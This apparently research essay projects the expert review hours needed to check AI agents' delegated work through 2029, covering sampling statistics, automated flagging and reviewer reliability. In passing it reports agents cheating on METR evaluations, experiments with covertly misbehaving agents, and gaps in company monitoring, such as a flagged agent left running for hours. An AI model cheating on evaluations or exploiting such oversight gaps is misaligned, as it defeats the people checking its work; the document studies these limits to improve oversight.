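These calculations count only expert time. If each attempt also costs C in computing, an accepted result costs (C + R)/p with independent retries, where C and R are in the same unit. For GPT-5 on GDPval, computing cost less than a dollar per attempt and review cost $86. Redwood Research estimates a higher computing cost for agents at their 50% horizon, about 3% of what a human would charge. If review costs another 25%, dividing the total by a success rate of one half gives 56% of the human cost. Free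 computing would lower that only to 50%, so cheaper models do little to reduce the cost of delegation unless review also gets cheaper.

Review time alone therefore sets a minimum horizon for each task. At a ratio of 0.25, the success rate has to exceed 25%, so on the constant-hazard curve a task can be at most twice as long as the horizon. A month-long task of 160 hours would need a horizon of 80 hours, which the base case reaches in January or August 2027, depending on the doubling time. If the work needs more careful review, at a ratio of 0.5, the same task would need a horizon of 160 hours, which the base case reaches in May 2027 or March 2028. When failures cluster on particular tasks, these thresholds still apply if the expert takes over after one rejected attempt.

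### Failures that are harder to find or repair

The calculations for the eight-hour task assume that better agents' failures are no harder to deal with than weaker agents' failures. Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, doubts this. In METR's January note on limitations, he argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, he expects its failures to be more complex and to require "more human labor per intervention".

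Kwa offers this as a judgement, without data. On the constant-hazard curve, doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours cuts the failure rate on an eight-hour task from 29% to 16%. Each failure would then have to take 84% longer to repair for total repair time to stay the same.

Complex failures can add only so many hours, because an expert who recognises a hopeless attempt can start over and spend no more than T hours on the task. The formula R + (1 − p)T already assumes the full T hours for every failure. More complex failures could therefore eliminate the time saved by repair, but they would push review hours above the formula's estimate only if the expert persisted too long with a bad attempt.

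Failures that are harder to *find* add review time with no such limit, because reviewers don't know in advance which results are sound and so spend longer checking good work too. In the constant-hazard column, raising the horizon from 16 to 128 hours reduces review per accepted eight-hour result from 2.8 hours to 2.1. That whole gain would disappear if the average review grew from 2 hours to 2.7 over the same period.

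Reviewers also miss some bad results, which R/p does not account for. Suppose they catch 90% of bad results and wrongly reject no good ones. At 50% success, about 9% of the results they accept are bad, and at 96% success 0.4% are. A more reliable agent can therefore reduce the share of accepted results that are bad by far more than it reduces review hours.

This may be why Kwa says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is poor, need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. On the constant-hazard curve, the 98% horizon is about 1/34 of the 50% horizon, or 28 minutes for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. To reach 98% on eight-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 275 hours on that curve, or nearly 400 hours on the logistic curve with β = 1. These figures are extrapolations, since Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about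 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

Fixing a few missed errors could take more hours than all the reviews. In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), or roughly 2% of all its results. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their savings estimates. If reviewers caught nine in ten of these mistakes and each one they missed took 1,000 hours to fix, the missed ones would add an expected 1.8 hours per attempt, about as long as the review itself.

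## What changes when only a share of tasks is reviewed

An organisation can keep average review time per finished task from growing by reviewing a smaller share of its tasks. If s is the share reviewed, the average is s × R. Since R doubles every D/b months, the organisation has to halve s every D/b months to hold the average constant.

The table shows the share that keeps the average at two hours per task in the base case.

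| Task length (hours) | Full review (hours) | Reached if D = 4 | Reached if D = 7 | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | April 2026 | April 2026 | 50% |
| 32 | 8 | August 2026 | November 2026 | 25% |
| 128 | 32 | April 2027 | January 2028 | 6.3% |
| 512 | 128 | December 2027 | March 2029 | 1.6% |

When a full review takes 128 hours, experts can check only one task in 64. The other 63 go into use unchecked, and about half of them fail if agents are working at their 50% horizon. Reviewing a small share of tasks therefore makes sense only when the tasks are much shorter than the horizon, or when reviewers are looking for a rare and serious failure, such as sabotage, and the quality of the work is checked some other way. On Ord's constant-hazard curve, agents fail 1% of eight-hour tasks once their horizon is about 550 hours. In the base case, they reach that horizon around the end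 of 2027 or in spring 2029.

People at AI companies already read only a tiny share of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. These reviewers are looking for harmful behaviour, and a transcript isn't always a finished task, so the figure can't be used as a value of s for ordinary work.

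### How many reviews a quality claim takes

Reviewing a sample can show how often the unreviewed work fails. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen results are all good is (1 − q)^n. Once n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, n clean reviews support the claim, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below q. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

n = ln 20 ÷ (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ **3/q**

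because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 reviews. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful model outputs, puts the number for 0.1% at just under 3,000.

The number of reviews the rule requires doesn't depend on how many tasks agents complete, but the total hours depend on how long each review takes. 300 reviews take 600 hours at 2 hours each, and 38,400 hours, or about 19 years of one expert's time, at 128 hours each. The total is 3R/q hours, which doubles every D/b months, as R does. Sampling reduces the hours but not their growth rate, unless the organisation accepts a weaker claim. An organisation that kept its budget at 600 hours could complete fewer than five of the 128-hour reviews,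 and even five that found no failures would only rule out failure rates above 45%.

These figures are minimums because they assume that reviewers find no failures. If reviewers find one failure, supporting the 1% claim takes about 470 reviews, and if they find two, it takes about 630. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 reviewed tasks.

Longer tasks also leave fewer tasks to sample from. Suppose agents do 51,200 hours of human-equivalent work a month, about as much as 320 full-time employees. If that work consists of eight-hour tasks, it produces 6,400 results, and 300 reviews cover less than 5% of them. If it consists of 512-hour tasks, it produces 100 results, so collecting 300 reviews would mean reviewing every result for three months.

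The rule of three needs a correction for a batch of only 100 results, because each review leaves fewer unchecked results. Even with the correction, an expert would have to review 95 of the 100 to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, which in a batch of this size means none.

### When clean reviews mislead

The rule of three assumes a random sample, a stable failure rate, and reviewers who find every fault.

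Reviewers can easily bias the sample by choosing short or familiar results. Even without that bias, a sample may contain less information than its size suggests if the results resemble each other. In Lijo's experiments with financial briefs, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which would put its error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings, so Lijo calls it generous to count them as 140 independent tests.

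The failure rate changes when the agent changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a track record collected under one model version, prompt or software set-up describes only that configuration. The rate also rises with task length. If the hazard is constant, meaning the risk of failure is the same at every point in a task, doubling the task's length raises a 1% failure rate to almost 2%. If task length doubles every four months and an organisation takes three months to collect its reviews, the measured rate describes shorter tasks than the agent now does. The monograph adds that, for rare failures with severe consequences, an organisation may never collect enough observations, and then even a record with no failures can't justify giving the agent more autonomy.

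If a review finds an existing fault only with probability d, the number of clean reviews needed rises to 3/(q × d). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes this adjustment for a 5% fault rate, which requires about 75 clean reviews if reviewers catch 80% of faults and 120 if they catch half. For a 1% rate and reviewers who catch half, 600 clean reviews are needed, which takes 76,800 hours at 128 hours each.

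The adjustment requires a value for d, which is hard to get. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring detection reasonably well takes about 100 confirmed faults. If one transcript in ten contains a fault, people have to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. Planting faults takes less work. The US Transportation Security Administration already does this at airports, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray feeds to see how often screeners notice them. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies, and report that no one has yet published such a test for the people who review monitors' flags. They warn that these tests probably overstate d, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

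For some faults, d may be close to zero if reviewers look only at the final output, as *From Review to Reuse* found.

### Random samples and automatic flags

If experts review a random share s of results and find a fault with probability d, the share of failures that pass unnoticed is

**1 − s × d**

With d at 0.9, 10% of failures get through when every task is reviewed, and 98.6% get through when a random 1.6% of tasks are reviewed. Random sampling at that rate can measure failures, but it prevents very few.

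Software can direct reviewers to the results most likely to be bad. If it flags a share f of all failures, and experts review everything flagged and catch a share d of the failures they see, the share of failures that gets through is 1 − f × d. The review hours then depend largely on how many good results the software also flags.

Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that search transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw, including answers that an agent could find without doing the task. For that flaw, the scanner based on GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the transcripts that people judged flawed and 16% of the rest. The next table assumes a tool with this realistic level of accuracy, a 1% failure rate, and d = 0.9.

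| Review policy | Tasks reviewed | Failures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 100% | 10% |
| Every flagged task | 16.5% | 37% |
| A random sample of the same size | 16.5% | 85% |
| A random sample of flagged tasks | 1.6% | 94% |
| A random sample of all tasks | 1.6% | 98.6% |

For the same review time, reviewing flagged tasks catches about four times as many failures. But when a full review takes 128 hours, reviewing every flagged task would take 21 hours per task, averaged over all tasks, and almost all of that time would be spent on false alarms. Unless the tool raises fewer false alarms over time, that average also doubles every D/b months.

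A single scanner caught between 17% and 93% of flawed transcripts across the four flaws and two scanner models. The scanners were used to find faults in benchmarks, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well software would flag bad work by agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on covertly misbehaving agents, in which sending only selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even at that rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms.

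When METR checks for cheating, people review only the flagged runs among about 1,000 per evaluation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A cheating run that no one flags counts as a success, which makes the estimated horizon longer.

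Estimating how many cases the flags miss requires reviewing a sample of the unflagged ones. *TensorBound* (2026) did this in a study of a type of bug in the software that compiles and runs AI models. Reviewers confirmed 264 genuine cases among the 780 records that passed an initial filter. They also checked 600 of the records the filter had excluded and found four more, which suggests that it missed about 45 in total and caught about 85% of the genuine cases. Because that estimate rests on four records, the number missed could plausibly be as high as 100, in which case the filter caught about 72%.

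An organisation that uses flags also has to review such a sample. To show that fewer than 1% of unflagged results are bad, it again needs about 300 full-length reviews that find nothing bad.

### Reviewers who expect good work

How carefully a reviewer checks may depend on how many errors they expect. Lijo (October 2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked the same kind of financial brief as in Lijo's lookup experiment, but only some drafts contained a planted error, and it could choose how many of the nine lines to look up.

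The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every draft and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in nine briefs (22.5%). It caught only three of the 12 faulty drafts, so d fell from 1 to 0.25. Based on the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

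Warning reviewers to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo also cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection but warning about it didn't.

The reviewer followed its instructions sensibly, since a full check isn't worthwhile at a 3% error rate, but it failed because that rate was false. The experiment is small and covers one model, planted errors and one kind of brief. Lijo says that it is not direct evidence about people, but they may have a related weakness, since research Lijo cites shows that people often miss rare items in visual searches.

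If human reviewers respond in a similar way, a sampling programme could make its own reviews less reliable. After a series of clean reviews, reviewers would expect fewer errors, check less and report even more clean results. If reviewers catch only a quarter of failures (d = 0.25), 300 clean reviews support a claim that the failure rate is below 4%, rather than the 1% they would support if reviewers caught every failure. Organisations can reduce this risk by not telling reviewers the agent's record and by regularly planting errors.

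### Estimating quality and approving each result

An organisation can review a sample of tasks to estimate how good a batch of work is, even after the work is in use, but the sample won't show whether a particular unreviewed result is good. Later review may be enough where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with many software changes, but a payment or a message to a customer has to be right before it goes out.

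Late review gives an agent time to do damage even when the monitoring works. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

Reviewing a result before use saves time on average if the failure rate, multiplied by d and by the hours lost to a missed failure, exceeds R. At a 1% failure rate and d = 0.9, a two-hour review is worthwhile if a missed failure would lose more than about 220 hours, while a 128-hour review is worthwhile only if it would lose more than about 14,200. But if the hours lost grow in proportion to task length, longer reviews remain as worthwhile as short ones.

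Sampling can also help decide which results need approval. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert verdicts on a set of pilot answers to choose a rule for releasing later answers without review. The rule keeps the error rate among released answers below a set limit, with a chosen level of confidence. This guarantee applies to the released answers as a group, so any one of them may still be wrong. A change in the agent or its tasks could also invalidate the rule.

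When only some tasks are reviewed, less reliable reviewers can increase the amount of review needed. *READY or Not* (2026) compares 496 policies for deciding which cases an agent may handle alone. When the assumed success rate of human review falls from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rises by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Each reviewed case then adds less to overall reliability, so the policies have to be stricter about which of the agent's results they accept without review. At 80%, 311 of the policies send every case to a person.

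If some tasks need approval before use, the review share s can't be lower than their share of all tasks. For example, if one task in ten is too risky to release unchecked, s is at least 10%, and when a full review takes 128 hours, the average is at least 12.8 review hours per task. As long as that group stays at 10% of tasks, this minimum average doubles every D/b months.

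## Projected review hours to the end of 2029 and what moves them most

In the base case, reviewing one task takes 29 to 128 expert hours by December 2027 and 312 to 8,192 hours by December 2029. The lower figures assume that task length doubles every seven months, and the higher figures assume that it doubles every four months. The next table applies the equations for T and R to three dates and three exponents. It also includes a doubling time of 3.6 months, the provisional figure from second-hand reports of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

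| Date | Doubling time (months) | Task length (hours) | Review hours, b = 0.7 | Review hours, b = 1 | Review hours, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 7 | 116 | 13 | 29 | 50 |
| | 4 | 512 | 37 | 128 | 294 |
| | 3.6 | 753 | 48 | 188 | 467 |
| December 2028 | 7 | 380 | 30 | 95 | 206 |
| | 4 | 4,096 | 158 | 1,024 | 3,566 |
| | 3.6 | 7,585 | 243 | 1,896 | 7,469 |
| December 2029 | 7 | 1,248 | 69 | 312 | 857 |
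| | 4 | 32,768 | 676 | 8,192 | 43,238 |
| | 3.6 | 76,450 | 1,222 | 19,112 | 119,501 |

With b at 1, a review in December 2027 takes between four working days and almost five weeks. The highest figure in the table for that month is 36 times the lowest. Two years later the highest is more than 1,700 times the lowest, so the later rows are of little use for predicting how long a review will take. Even a small cut in the doubling time, from 4 months to 3.6, raises review hours by 47% in December 2027 and more than doubles them by December 2029.

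The table extrapolates far beyond its data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the tasks in its original time-horizon suite mostly took contractors eight hours or less. METR trusts its measurements up to 16 hours, and a 512-hour task is 32 times as long as that. It is also about 76 times as long as the average GDPval task, which supplied the evidence for the review-to-task ratio.

### Changing one input at a time

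The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the rest stay at their base values. The doubling time is four months except where it is the input being changed. Each figure is the higher result divided by the lower one.

| Input | Values compared | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Benchmark length, or 33 times shorter | 33 | 33 | 33 |
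| Review share | 100% or 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Review-to-task ratio at 8 hours | 0.5 or 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubling time | 4 or 7 months | 4.4 | 11 | 26 |
| Scaling exponent | 1 or 0.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Success rate | 50% or 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The review share changes the average hours per finished task, and the success rate changes the hours per accepted result. The other inputs change the hours for a single review.

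Among the inputs that an organisation doesn't simply choose, task length has the largest effect on projected review hours for the end of 2027. The factor of 33 is an upper figure, Naam's estimate of the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's own work at 80% success. At 50% success, the gap was 13 or 20 in October 2026, which would still give task length a much larger effect than the ratio, the doubling time or the exponent.

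By the end of 2029, the doubling time rises from fourth place to second. The exponent b overtakes the ratio, and it would rank first if its range were 0.7 to 1.2 instead of 0.7 to 1. Its factor would then be 8 in December 2027 and 64 in December 2029. The ranking depends partly on how wide a range each input gets, and the range for b is the hardest to defend because no one seems to have timed reviews of tasks of very different lengths.

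Unlike the growth rate of horizons, the share of tasks reviewed is under an organisation's control. Reviewing 5% of tasks instead of all of them cuts review hours by a factor of 20, but it leaves the other 95% unchecked.

### Why some effects grow

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications in the projection into additions, which makes it clear which effects grow with time. Let T₀ be the horizon in April 2026, g the factor by which real tasks are shorter than benchmark tasks, and r the ratio for an eight-hour task. Then

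**log₂ R = log₂(8r) + b × (log₂(T₀/8) − log₂ g + m/D)**

With the base values, log₂(8r) and log₂(T₀/8) are both 1 and log₂ g is 0, so the right-hand side is 1 + b × (1 + m/D). In December 2027, m is 20, so with D = 4 and b = 1 it equals 7, and 2⁷ is the 128 hours in the table.

The ratio r is outside the bracket and separate from m, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds log₂ 5 to the sum at every date, which multiplies review hours by five. The review share s and the success rate p also shift the sum by a constant amount at every date. Calculating average hours per finished task adds log₂ s to the sum, and calculating hours per accepted result subtracts log₂ p.

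The gap g is inside the bracket but doesn't change m. Its effect is constant over time but depends on b. A gap of 33 changes review hours 33-fold if b is 1, about 12-fold if b is 0.7, and 66-fold if b is 1.2.

The doubling time divides m, so its effect grows over time. At b = 1, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four adds m × (1/4 − 1/7) to the sum, or one extra doubling of review hours every 9.3 months. This effect passes the fivefold effect of the ratio in early 2028 and the 20-fold effect of the review share in August 2029. It would pass the 33-fold effect of task length in March 2030.

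The exponent b multiplies the whole bracket, which is the number of times task length has doubled from eight hours. With a four-month doubling time, that number is 6 in December 2027, so lowering b by 0.3 removes 1.8 doublings of review hours, which divides the projection by 3.5. By December 2029 the number is 12, and the same change divides the projection by 12.1. If task length doubles every seven months, the bracket grows more slowly, and the same change divides the projection by only 2.2 in 2027 and 4.5 in 2029.

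An organisation planning for the end of 2027 would therefore learn most from recording the length of its own delegated tasks and timing a sample of reviews. For 2029 it would also need the two growth inputs, and a small error in either could outweigh the accuracy gained by measuring the other inputs carefully.

### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time assumes that the others stay fixed, which is often wrong. The success rate is the clearest case, because an organisation that wants 80% success instead of 50% from the same agent has to give it shorter tasks. On METR's curve with a steepness of 1, those tasks are a quarter as long. In December 2027, with a four-month doubling time, the organisation would delegate 128-hour tasks instead of 512-hour ones, and each review would take 32 hours instead of 128. If attempts are independent, review per accepted result would fall from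 256 hours to 40, a factor of 6.4, compared with 1.6 if task length stayed fixed. Review per hour of accepted work would still fall only by a factor of 1.6, because four short tasks replace each long one.

Task length and the review-to-task ratio are also connected. If a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap comes only from the difference between newcomers' and insiders' hours, the ratio has to rise tenfold to offset that part of the fall in task length, and only the remaining factor of 3.3 reduces review hours.

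It is safer to take the ratio and the horizon from the same kind of worker. GDPval's ratio of 0.27 fits the horizon of about 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's research tasks, if OpenAI's time estimates are for insiders. A ratio of 0.1 suits METR's task lengths better when the reviewer knows the project. The base case combines a METR horizon with a ratio close to GDPval's, so it probably overstates review hours for such a reviewer.

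The exponent also matters less when tasks are short. If task length starts from 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it reaches only 15 hours in December 2027. At that length, review hours at b = 1 are just 1.2 times those at b = 0.7, because 15 hours is less than double the eight hours at which all the curves meet. By December 2029 the ratio is still only 3.3, compared with 12 in the sensitivity table.

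### Three scenarios

Each scenario below combines values that are consistent with each other. The slow and middle scenarios describe research work like OpenAI's, in which people delegate tasks at the agents' 50% horizon. The slow scenario assumes that horizons grow at the long-run rate and that reviewers can sample the work. The middle scenario assumes that horizons double every five months, as OpenAI's success rates suggest, and that serious errors could be anywhere in the work. The fast scenario describes self-contained software projects with many connections between their parts. It assumes that an organisation chooses tasks at the 80% horizon, because a failed attempt would waste a long review.

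| Assumption | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at the start | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 16 hours, April 2026 |
| Doubling time (months) | 7 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Ratio at 8 hours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Exponent | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Review share | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These assumptions give the following task lengths and review hours.

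| Date | Slow: task | Slow: review | Middle: task | Middle: review | Fast: task | Fast: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 9 | 2.1 | 15 | 3.8 | 188 | 35 |
| December 2028 | 29 | 4.9 | 81 | 20 | 1,896 | 566 |
| December 2029 | 95 | 11 | 427 | 107 | 19,112 | 9,057 |

At the end of 2027, a review takes about two hours in the slow scenario, half a working day in the middle one and most of a working week in the fast one. The fast result is about one-thirteenth of the 467 hours in the projection table for the same doubling time and exponent, because the tasks are shorter (a factor of 5.3) and the ratio is lower (a factor of 2.5).

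Reviews first take 40 hours, a full working week, around the start of 2028 in the fast scenario, in May 2029 in the middle one, and in mid-2031 in the slow one. In the base case, they reach this point in May 2027 or March 2028. The middle scenario therefore supports the idea that reviews could take weeks by the end of 2029, but not that they will by the end of 2027.

Review hours could be higher than projected in the slow and middle scenarios, because OpenAI's researchers steer agents through tasks that the agents can't finish alone, and someone has to judge that work too. They could also be far lower. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks about 16 minutes long with 80% success. If an organisation delegated only tasks that agents complete at that success rate, and the length of those tasks doubled every 19 months, they would be about an hour long by December 2029. A review would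 then take 16 minutes at b = 1, or 29 minutes at b = 0.7.

The scenarios also leave out AI help for reviewers. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the same advances would probably improve the tools for checking work. If those tools had halved review time every year since April 2026, the fast scenario's 35 hours in December 2027 would be 11, and its 9,057 hours in December 2029 would be about 710. Without a measured rate of improvement, this example shows only that the fast scenario could overstate review hours by a factor of ten or more by 2029.

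### Forecasts of task horizons

Published forecasts offer a check on the task lengths, though recent ones have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. At the time, METR had just measured GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. Six months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

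That result overtook a more cautious forecast from January 2026, which Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written while she was on METR's staff. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She gave more weight to the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. She thought horizons already exceeded 100 hours on tasks specified that well.

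The original *AI 2027* scenario, as Naam describes it, was faster still, with agents completing software tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027. At the slow end, *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, starts from a five-hour horizon in November 2025 and doubles it every seven months. The table compares these forecasts with the base case and converts them to review hours at a ratio of 0.25.

| Forecast | Date | Task length (hours) | Base case, D = 4 | Base case, D = 7 | Review hours implied |
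|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 | 64 | 35 | 6 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | End of 2026 | Over 100 | 64 | 35 | Over 25 |
| *AI 2027*, original, from Naam | End of 2027 | Over 2,000 | 512 | 116 | Over 500 |
| *AI Doubling Rate* | March 2028 | 80 | 861 | 156 | 20 |
| *AI Doubling Rate* | December 2029 | 640 | 32,768 | 1,248 | 160 |

To reach Cotra's March figure, the horizon would have to double about every three months from 16 hours in April, or already have been longer than 16 hours by then. The second is plausible for METR's kind of task. The course page uses the same doubling time as the base case, but its projection is half as high because its trend gives only about eight hours in April 2026. It is the least authoritative of these sources because it doesn't address whether growth might change.

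Forecasts of checking time are harder to find than forecasts of horizons. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini and colleagues expect checking to take more time as tasks get longer, but gives no estimate in hours.

### If the doubling time changes

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time, but some forecasters think it is shrinking. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say people strongly disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as developers put more effective computing power into models, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". They had used horizons to forecast when AI would automate coding, but now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they don't know what horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would.

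A small change to the base case illustrates the problem. Suppose the first doubling after April 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

By December 2027 the horizon is about 1,530 hours, and a review at b = 1 takes 382 hours, three times the base-case figure. The horizon reaches about 635,000 hours by December 2028. It becomes infinite in August 2029, because the doubling times add up to no more than 40 months, however many doublings there are.

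If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, a review takes 76 hours in December 2027 and about 880 in December 2029, compared with 8,192 in December 2029 in the base case. A one-off gain followed by slower growth would also lower the projection. Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from adding tools such as code interpreters and verification software, not from larger models. If that gain ran out and the doubling time went from four months back to seven at the end of 2026, reviews would take 53 hours in December 2027 and 565 in December 2029.

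The strongest recent evidence for faster growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are significantly uncertain about it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

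If that range applied directly to a seven-month doubling time, the doubling time would fall to between 5.4 and 2.3 months, and a review in December 2027 would take about 50 to 1,500 hours. This conversion is doubtful because the assessment concerned Anthropic's internal capability index, not task horizons, but it shows how little the finding narrows a projection.

Lifland and his co-authors nevertheless expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. thezvi puts the probability slightly below 50%. If such a system arrived, the doubling time would probably keep falling, and companies would have good reason to let AI do most of the reviewing. The equation for R holds the reviewer's speed constant, so its projections would then be unreliable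 even for the near future.

### Where the arithmetic stops describing anything

The base case reaches 32,768-hour tasks in December 2029 if horizons double every four months. At 2,000 working hours a year, such a task is about 16 person-years of work, and reviewing it would take one expert 8,192 hours, or about four years. An organisation is unlikely to assign that review to one person or wait four years for the result.

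The projection loses its practical meaning once a full-time expert needs longer than the doubling time to finish a review, because agents can then do tasks twice as long before the expert has judged the first one. With a four-month doubling time, b at 1 and 160 working hours a month, this happens at 640 review hours, which the base case reaches in September 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, it doesn't happen until early 2031. The base-case figures for December 2028 and December 2029 with a four-month doubling time are therefore best read as amounts of work to share among reviewers.

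The work would also come in smaller pieces. Cotra points out that dividing a one-hour debugging job among several people would be hopeless, while a month-long project is fairly easy to divide and a year-long one nearly always should be divided. She suggests that many large software projects may be made up of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

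The next table shows how review time would change if a 32,768-hour project were divided into about 410 pieces of 80 hours each. It doesn't include checking that the pieces fit together.

| Exponent | Review of the whole project at once (hours) | Review of one 80-hour piece | Total for all the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 676 | 10 | 4,106 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 20 | 8,192 |
| 1.2 | 43,238 | 32 | 12,983 |

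At b = 1, 50 reviewers could finish all the pieces in about a month. Dividing the project cuts review time by 70% at b = 1.2 but multiplies it by six at b = 0.7.

If organisations split every task longer than 80 hours into tasks of at most 80 hours, review time per task would stop growing at 20 hours in the base case. Tasks reach 80 hours in January 2027 if horizons double every four months, or in August 2027 if they double every seven. After that, larger projects would increase the number of reviews but not the time each one takes.

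Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might be a two-month task. At 160 hours a month and a ratio of 0.25, reviewing the plan would take 80 hours, compared with 240 for the whole project. If planning always took a third of the project's length, the longest single review would be a third as long but would keep growing at the same rate.

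She also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working hours. That might be a better measure of how hard a task is for agents. But the ratio of review to work has only been measured in one person's working hours, so a review projection based on calendar time would have no measured ratio to use.

Experienced reviewers may become scarcer over three years. Murray reports Catalini's warning that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people learn to judge quality. Organisations may then have to use slower or less reliable reviewers, which would raise the ratio even if agents and tasks stayed the same.

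The amount of work agents do could also grow faster than the length of each task. OpenAI says its median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If the amount of work grew as fast as spending and experts reviewed all of it, total review hours at b = 1 would also have risen 62%.
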